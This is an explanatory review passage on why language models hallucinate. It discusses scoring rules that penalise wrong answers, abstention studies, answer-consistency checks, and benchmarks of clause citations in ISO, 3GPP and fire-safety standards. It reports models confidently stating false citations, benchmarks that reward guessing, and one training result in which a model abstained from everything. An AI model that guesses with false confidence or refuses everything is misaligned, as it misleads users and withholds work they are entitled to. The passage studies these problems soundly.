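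### Why models guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the preprint of the *Nature* paper on scoring and hallucination, trace guessing to both stages of training. For the first stage, learning to predict text, they compare writing a true statement with the seemingly easier task of telling true statements from false ones. Any model can be used for the second task by checking whether it gives a statement more than a certain probability. If it can't tell the two apart, it will also write false statements:

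$$
\mathrm{err}\;\ge\;2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}-\frac{|\mathcal V|}{|\mathcal E|}-\delta
$$

$\mathrm{err}$ is the share of the model's output that is false, and $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ is its error rate at telling true statements from random false ones in an even mixture of the two. $|\mathcal V|$ and $|\mathcal E|$ are the numbers of valid and false statements. $\delta$ measures one kind of miscalibration, which is usually small after this stage.

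A birthday has 364 wrong dates for each right one, so the fraction is tiny. If the training text never mentions someone's birthday, the model can sort right dates from wrong ones no better than chance, so $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ is about one half and the bound is close to 1. A model that always answered "I don't know" would avoid these errors, but it would predict text very poorly.

Article numbers are somewhat less arbitrary than birthdays, since laws tend to begin with definitions and put penalties near the end. But a model can't work out the number 20 from the idea of portability. It has to have seen the two together, probably many times. The text of the Saudi law must appear online more than once, so the theorem about facts that appear exactly once doesn't fully explain these errors. Kalai and colleagues similarly note that models invent book and article titles, even though real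 titles usually appear in several places. They suggest that neural networks simply store such facts less reliably than databases do.

Later training is supposed to remove these errors, but developers judge the results with tests that reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks in 2025. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit at most. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) finds the same pattern in four older benchmarks. It adds that when developers also train models on a benchmark's questions, the training directly rewards guessing.

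### What a wrong answer should cost

Kalai and colleagues' penalty of $t/(1-t)$ points follows from a short calculation. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one costs $L$, a model that is right with probability $p$ can expect to score

$$
p-(1-p)L
$$

by answering. This is above zero only if $p>L/(1+L)$. To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence $t$, set $t=L/(1+L)$ and solve for the penalty:

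$$
L=\frac{t}{1-t}
$$

At $t=0.75$ this gives $0.75/0.25=3$ points, which the preprint misprints as 2. A model that is 80% likely to be right gains $0.8-0.2\times3=0.2$ points on average by answering. At 70% it loses $0.3\times3-0.7=0.2$ points and should abstain.

This rule would greatly change the Saudi results. Nemotron was right on 29% of the questions and gave false citations on 53%, so it would score at most $0.29-3\times0.53=-1.30$ points per question. The program that always answered "no such article" would score 0.30.

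### Objections to the scoring rule

Stating the penalty in the question, as Kalai and colleagues recommend, helps only if models adjust to it. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) found that small open models hardly do. Moon tested 12 versions of four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on short factual questions. At a threshold of $t=0.75$, they abstained 20% of the time. Adding a line telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. But with that line in place, raising $t$ from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the abstention rate by 0.8 percentage points, when it should have gone up.

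The models might have ignored the threshold $t$ because they couldn't estimate how likely they were to be right. Moon tested this by giving them that probability. A model told that its answer has an 80% chance of being right should give the answer when $t$ is 0.5 and withhold it when $t$ is 0.9. The models averaged 0.037 on a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold.

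Larger models respond better. The four leading models that Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more as $t$ rose. But when $t$ was 0.75 or 0.9, all four were too confident and scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering.

The rule would also fail on Saudi law because of overconfidence. The models in Alrajeh's test stated a confidence of at least 0.8 for 91% of their false citations, so a model with those confidence figures that followed the rule perfectly at $t=0.75$ would still have given nearly all of them. The average confidence was 0.91 for false citations and 0.95 for correct answers, which leaves almost no room for a threshold between them.

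A developer could instead have a separate program adjust the confidence scores, using questions with known answers, and decide when to withhold an answer. Moon found that this worked fairly well when the adjustment came from the same set of questions. When he applied an adjustment from one collection of trivia questions to another, the results at $t=0.75$ were worse than telling the model it could abstain. An adjustment based on the GDPR would probably fail badly on Saudi law, because answers with a confidence of 0.9 are usually right about the GDPR but often wrong about Saudi law.

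Training seems more promising than instructions. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderately rewarding abstention during training significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models. Moon also cites less encouraging results, including a study in which such training led a model to abstain from everything.

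*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) agrees that current tests encourage guessing but argues that some hallucination is unavoidable however the tests are scored. Kalai and colleagues reply that a program could avoid hallucinating entirely by answering a fixed list of questions from a database and saying "I don't know" to everything else. The disagreement is therefore about whether a broadly useful model could be as reliable.

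The theory also does little to define what makes a statement true. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier version, by Kalai and Vempala, counts something as a fact if it belongs to the body of documents that the training text comes from. This matters for Article 32 of the Saudi law, whose old wording was once accurate and is presumably still online. A model could reproduce that wording faithfully and still mislead someone about the current law.

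Li, Yi and Chen (2025) object more generally that tests and regulation focus on errors that are easy to verify and miss fluent distortions. An answer that cites the right article but summarises it misleadingly would earn full marks in Alrajeh's test. Kalai and colleagues concede that real users seldom say how confident they want a model to be.

### Asking the same question several times

A model's behaviour might be a better guide than its stated confidence. Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, borrowed an idea from detectives, who interview witnesses separately and compare their accounts. They had each of several models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, list 1,000 titles of books and articles on computer science. They counted a title as invented if a web search for its exact words found nothing.

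They then asked the model three times, in separate sessions, who had written each title, and had the same model estimate how far the author lists overlapped. When asked directly whether "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey" existed, the model answered yes. When asked for the authors, it named Ran Gelles, Ankur Moitra and Amit Sahai in one session and Anup Rao and Amir Yehudayoff in another. The names often changed between sessions when a title was invented, but the models often recalled them correctly when it was real.

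The method also works on newer models. Kalai and colleagues had each of four models answer 4,326 factual questions twice, then had the same model judge whether the two answers agreed. If they didn't, the model abstained. The share of wrong answers in this table is the share of right answers minus the published net score (right minus wrong).

| Model | Right | Wrong | Right, with the check | Wrong, with the check |
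|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

GPT-5's accuracy fell by 7 points, and its error rate fell by 30. Most users would probably accept that tradeoff, but a leaderboard that counted only right answers would rank the more careful version lower. This is good evidence that ordinary scoring discourages a useful safeguard, but not that it caused the guessing.

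The evidence is weaker for law, since many of the consistent answers in Dahl and colleagues' study were false. Nobody seems to have tried the method on the Saudi law. A model biased towards Article 13 might cite it every time, and the check would then pass a false citation.

Asking about a detail could help here, as it did with authors. If a model cites Article 13 for data transfers, a program could ask in a new session what Article 13 is about. An answer about informing people would contradict the citation. When the text of the law is available, though, looking up the article is simpler and more reliable.

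Developers can also use agreement between a model's answers in training. The method in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025) groups a model's answers to the same question by meaning and treats a large group as a sign of confidence. It rewards the model for saying "sure" about answers in large groups and "unsure" about the rest. This could make the model's stated confidence more informative, but it would also reward confidence in mistakes the model makes consistently.

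### The most accurate model and its hallucination rate

At least one major leaderboard now penalises wrong answers. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, introduced a test of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics in six fields, including law. The test's main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which is the scoring rule with $t=0.5$. The test is one of nine that make up the company's overall ranking, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

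Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the best models scored only slightly above 0 when the test came out in November 2025. A revised version in October 2026 dropped the questions that had become too easy. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%.

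The page also gives a hallucination rate, which leaves out the questions a model got right:

$$
\text{hallucination rate}=\frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong}+\text{partly right}+\text{not attempted}}
$$

Fable 5.1 had an accuracy of 68% and a score of 46, so it got 22% of the questions wrong. It answered the remaining 10% partly or not at all, so its hallucination rate is $22/32$, or about 69%. The same arithmetic gives an estimate of Gemini 4 Carbon's accuracy from its score of 54 and its published hallucination rate of 11%.

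| Model | Right | Wrong | Partly right or not attempted | Score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 | about 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | about 5% | about 37% | 54 | 11% |

A rate of 69% means that when Fable 5.1 doesn't get a question right, it has usually given a wrong answer instead of abstaining. About three quarters of the answers it gives are still right. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that it attempted 93.4% of the older set of questions and had a hallucination rate of 72.6% on that set.

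The rate can also rise when a model improves. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and abstains on 30, for a rate of $20/50$, or 40%. If it learns the answers to 20 of the questions it had skipped, it still makes 20 errors, but its rate rises to $20/30$, or 67%. The share of all questions a model gets wrong is a better measure of how often it will mislead someone.

Which of the two models is better depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. With no penalty, Fable 5.1 scores about 9 points higher. The two are level when the penalty is a little over half a point ($t\approx0.35$). At $t=0.75$, where the penalty is 3 points, Gemini 4 Carbon would score about 45 and Fable 5.1 would score 2. These figures assume that neither model changes its behaviour when told the penalty, but a model that followed the rule would abstain more.

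## Technical standards: clause numbers that change and texts behind paywalls

Anyone can read the Saudi and European laws online, so Alrajeh could check every article number a model gave. Such checking is often impossible with technical standards, the agreed requirements for things like fire doors, mobile networks and computer security. Many standards bodies sell their texts, and a new edition can renumber most of the clauses.

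### How to cite a standard

A full citation gives the publishing body, the standard's number, the year and the clause. In "ISO/IEC 27001:2022, A.8.2", ISO and IEC are the two international bodies that publish the standard, 27001 is its number, 2022 is the edition and A.8.2 is an item in Annex A. The standard covers how an organisation manages information security, and Annex A lists controls, which are safeguards such as backups and staff screening.

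The year can mislead, because national bodies republish international standards under their own dates. In 2018, the Bureau of Indian Standards first issued the 2013 text of ISO/IEC 27002, a companion standard with guidance on each control. According to BSI's *What's new about ISO/IEC 27002:2022?*, the British edition before the 2022 revision carries the year 2017. A program needs both the publisher and the year to identify which text a writer used.

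### One control, two numbers

Control A.9.2.3 in the 2013 edition of ISO/IEC 27001 covers privileged access rights, the special powers of administrator accounts. In the 2022 edition, the same control is A.8.2. The American National Standards Institute's *ISO/IEC 27001:2013 & ISO/IEC 27001:2022 Comparison* includes a table showing where this control and some other items moved.

| Number | 2013 edition | 2022 edition |
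|---|---|---|
| A.9.2.3 | Management of privileged access rights | no such control |
| A.8.2 | Information classification (a heading) | Privileged access rights |
| A.8.2.1 | Classification of information | no such control |
| A.5.12 | no such control | Classification of information |
| 10.1 | Nonconformity and corrective action | Continual improvement |
| 10.2 | Continual improvement | Nonconformity and corrective action |

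If an auditor writes that a company "fails ISO 27001 A.8.2" and gives no year, the problem could be with how the company classifies documents (2013 edition) or with its administrator accounts (2022 edition). Cloudaware's *A.8.2 Information classification* still lists the 2013 meaning. Because A.8.2 exists in both editions, looking it up can't show which one the auditor meant.

A.9.2.3 is less ambiguous because, of these two editions, only the 2013 one has it. But a program that held only the 2022 edition would report it as invented. The number's format helps a little, since the 2013 controls have three numbers after the letter and the 2022 controls have two. The format doesn't help identify the edition for clauses 10.1 and 10.2, because the revision swapped them.

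Leaving out the "A" also makes a control number look like a clause number. The Art of Service's *ISO 27001:2022* labels the control "ISO 27001:2022 8.2", but clause 8.2 in the main body of the standard covers risk assessment.

The revision cut the controls from 114 to 93. It merged 56 controls into 24, added 11 and kept the other 58 separate. Organisations had until 31 October 2025 to move to the new edition, so for three years people were writing about both. A model's training text probably contains many references to each edition, often without the edition's year.

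A conversion table is the obvious remedy, as it is for Bible verses. Annex B of ISO/IEC 27002:2022 contains one, according to Ireland's standards body, NSAI. But some numbers have several counterparts. Control 8.15, on logging, replaces three old controls, and the old A.18.2.3 corresponds to parts of both 5.36 and 8.8. Free copies of the table can also contain errors. The one from DeepSeas (2024), a security company, gives A.18.1.2 as the old number for both intellectual property and the protection of records. It omits A.18.1.3, so one of those two entries is almost certainly a misprint.

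Converting a 2013 clause number to its 2022 equivalent doesn't update the quoted wording. ISMS.online's *Purpose of Control 8.2* lists changes to the guidance on privileged access, including new advice to keep thorough logs. Even where the substance stayed the same, a faithful quotation from 2013 may not match the 2022 text. One 14-word note in ISO/IEC 27001 changed only "may" to "can", a word distance of 1/14, or about 0.07. ISO's drafting rules use "may" for permission and "can" for possibility, so an editor would care about the difference.

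### Checking a text that few people can read

Free tables list the controls in ISO/IEC 27001, so someone without a copy of the standard can still check whether a cited control exists. A.8.35, for example, doesn't exist in the 2022 edition, where the A.8 controls end at A.8.34. Checking a quotation, however, requires the text of the standard.

Most people can read only paraphrases of the standard. The Art of Service writes that organisations must limit and manage the "granting and use" of privileged access rights. CertBetter's *ISO 27001 Annex A Control 8.2 Privileged access rights Explained With Examples* uses the wording "restrict and manage the allocation and use". The two agree in meaning, but a reader without the standard can't tell which is closer to its wording. A model that learned from such pages could explain the control correctly and still misquote it. A web search for the quoted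 words might then find the paraphrase and seem to confirm the quotation.

Paraphrases can also lose conditions. CertBetter says that the control "requires organisations" to restrict these rights. BSI's *ISO/IEC 27001*, a guide to the 2013 edition, explains that the controls in Annex A are requirements only for organisations that have declared them applicable. A model could cite the right control and describe it accurately but be wrong about whether a particular company has to follow it.

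Researchers who buy a standard may not be allowed to publish its clauses as an answer key, so other people can't rerun the test or find mistakes in the key. The researchers could publish clause numbers and scores, but readers would have to trust their judgement of whether the quotations were accurate. A standards body could help by running a service that accepts a quotation and a clause number and reports only whether they match. Free Law Project already offers a similar service for citations to American cases.

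### Standards that anyone can read

RFCs, the documents that define many internet protocols, are free, and their text never changes after publication. A revision gets a new number, so the RFC number alone identifies the edition, though a reader still has to find out whether a later RFC has replaced it. Section numbers can change between editions. The "404 Not Found" error, for example, is in section 10.4.5 of RFC 2616, from 1999, and in section 15.5.5 of RFC 9110, from 2022.

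3GPP, the partnership that writes the specifications for mobile networks, keeps a specification's number when it revises the text and adds a version number. For example, "TS 24.501 V17.7.1, clause 5.5.1" covers how a phone registers with a 5G network. The specifications are free to download. Manvattira, Xu and colleagues collected 2,137 of them from 3GPP's archive for *DeepSpecs* (2025), a question-answering system that compares successive versions of each clause line by line. It also searches 997 approved change requests, in which engineers explained why they wanted a change. A program can use these records to recover much of a clause's history, which would be difficult for an outsider to do with an ISO standard.

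### Clause numbers in mobile specifications

*CellularS2-Bench* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to an exact check of clause citations. It has 4,500 questions about three 3GPP specifications, and each question requires an answer and the clause, table or figure that supports it. Another 969 questions require information from several clauses, or from tables and figures. A scoring program compares the cited identifiers with an answer key and gives credit only if the response includes every identifier in the key. It apparently does not penalize extra identifiers.

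They tested six models alone and with a system that retrieves passages and organises the facts in them. The table shows the share of fully correct answers for two of the models.

| Question | GPT-5.6 Terra alone | GPT-5.6 Terra with the system | Claude Sonnet 5 alone | Claude Sonnet 5 with the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer stated in one clause | 37% | 89% | 36% | 87% |
| Answer spread over several clauses | 21% | 71% | 19% | 90% |
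| Answer in a table or figure | 48% | 64% | 52% | 89% |

On the 4,500 questions, the clause score was 0% for every model alone and between 88% and 100% with the system. The score probably measures the search more than the models, so the zeros may not be evidence that models can't cite clauses from memory. Xie and colleagues write at one point that they matched the identifiers attached to the retrieved passages. A model without retrieval has no such passages, so it would score zero whatever it wrote. With the system, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-30B also had identical clause scores on both kinds of open question (96.47% and 94.00%), which would be a strange coincidence if each model had chosen its own citations.

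A model could also find the right clauses and still answer wrongly. On the questions about tables and figures, GPT-5.6 Terra had a clause score of 100% but answered only 64% correctly. A value in a table can depend on its row, its column and a condition stated elsewhere, so a model can cite the correct table and misread it.

Xie and colleagues had another language model grade the responses for correctness. For 1,500 of the questions, they could have checked the exact wording instead, because each answer appears word for word in a single clause.

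The specifications are open, so the team could also check other researchers' answer keys. In one set of 278 questions about tables, they corrected 38 wrong answers and removed three questions whose tables they couldn't find. Outsiders could not easily check a benchmark built on a standard they would have to buy.

### Following references to other clauses

Standards use cross-references to avoid repetition. One 3GPP specification may define a feature while another sets the conditions for using it. A semantic search can miss the clause that sets those conditions because its wording has little in common with the question.

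Manvattira and colleagues' program reads references such as "see clause 5.1.6.4 of TS 38.214" and fetches the clause by number. They tested it on references from 547 passages, using only those that a language model had selected as helpful, a selection that experts then checked. The program found 71% of the helpful clauses, compared with 23% for Chat3GPP, an earlier system that searches by wording and meaning. The test favours the new program because every right answer was a clause that the passage named, but the result is still good evidence that clause numbers are useful for finding text as well as checking it.

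The difference was much smaller when a language model graded the answers. For 573 questions from engineers' forums and a teaching website, the grader compared each answer with one from GPT-4o without retrieval. GPT-4.1 won 95.4% of these comparisons when it used the new program and 93.7% when it used Chat3GPP. The grader judged accuracy and helpfulness but was not told to check clause numbers, so a good explanation with a wrong clause number could still have won.

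*Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) introduces SearchFireSafety, a test on South Korean fire rules. One of its questions is whether an open corridor counts towards the floor area used to decide if a storey is "windowless", a classification that can make sprinklers mandatory. A storey is windowless if its usable openings total no more than 1/30 of its floor area. Suppose the area is 1,015 square metres with the corridor and 900 without it. The limit is then about 33.8 or 30 square metres, so a storey with 32 square metres of openings is windowless only if the corridor counts. The fire decree doesn't settle this itself but refers to Article 119 of a building decree, which measures floor area from the centre lines of the walls.

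Chae and colleagues collected 876 questions that the National Fire Agency had answered and measured how well search programs found the provisions its officers had cited. Following references raised the share of these provisions found in the first ten results from 48.7% to 53.3% for one program, but only from 53.8% to 54.7% for a better one.

They also wrote 3,395 multiple-choice questions that each depend on two linked provisions. When a model was given only one of the two, the correct answer was "cannot be determined".

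| Model | Right with no text | Abstained with one provision | Right with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.6% | 72.1% | 85.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 60.5% | 54.4% | 86.1% |
| Exaone 3.5 7.8B | 58.4% | 52.3% | 81.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.3% | 51.3% | 79.5% |
| HyperClovaX 14B | 65.1% | 43.0% | 84.5% |

Chae and colleagues treat a failure to abstain as hallucination, which is too strong because models could often pick the right answer with no text at all, as the first column shows. Under this definition, a model that remembered the missing provision and answered correctly would be hallucinating. Its answer would still go against its instructions, and a user couldn't trace it to the text supplied. Further training on legal text made the two Qwen models more accurate when given both provisions but less likely to abstain when given only one.

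A lookup in the Korean rules can also fail because of a provision's format or date. About 2% of the provisions contained tables or formulas stored as images, which the team had to transcribe before a program could search them. In 2022 the government split the old fire code into two new ones. Chae and colleagues report that models such as GPT-4o often give the obsolete standards, but don't provide a figure.

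### Experts grading answers on a fire code

*Towards a Benchmark for Fire Safety Code Interpretation* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on Hong Kong's fire code with 400 multiple-choice and 100 open questions. When told which code applied, the models answered 66% to 90% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. Architects and fire engineers graded a few models' answers to the open questions, and those models' average accuracy scores ranged from 57% to 66%.

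One question describes a restaurant for 80 people whose main door opens inwards. A door that serves more than 30 people must open in the direction of escape, so a model could quote a rule for smaller rooms perfectly and still give dangerous advice.

The graders considered clause citations only as part of the accuracy score. An answer that cited a real but irrelevant clause kept 80% of the marks, while one with fabricated content kept 30%. Qiu and colleagues don't report how many answers made each mistake. The code is free to access, so a program could have looked up every clause number.

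The team dropped 32 of the 100 open questions because the expert graders disagreed too much about the answers, and it notes that even the government department responsible for the code may interpret a provision in different ways. The edition was also unclear, because the instructions named the "Code of Practice for Fire Safety in Buildings 2011" but the answer key followed the 2024 version, which keeps 2011 in its title.

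### What remains unmeasured

Few studies check clause citations exactly, and none of these four compares quoted wording with the standard.

| Test | Clause numbers | Quoted wording |
|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues, 3GPP | matched exactly, but probably those of the retrieved passages | not checked |
| Manvattira and colleagues, 3GPP | checked in search results, not in answers | not checked |
| Chae and colleagues, Korean fire rules | checked in search results, not in answers | not checked |
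| Qiu and colleagues, Hong Kong fire code | part of the experts' accuracy grade | not checked |

It is therefore unknown how often current models invent clause numbers, attach real ones to the wrong requirement or misquote a standard. None of the four tests covers an ISO standard or an electrical code, and none measures how often models confuse two editions.

A researcher could easily test some of this with the free tables for ISO/IEC 27001. They could ask a model for the title of A.8.2 in each edition, then for the title of A.9.2.3 in the 2022 edition, which has no control with that number. A program could score the answers without the paid text. RFCs would be the easiest place to start testing exact quotation, because every section is free and its wording never changes.
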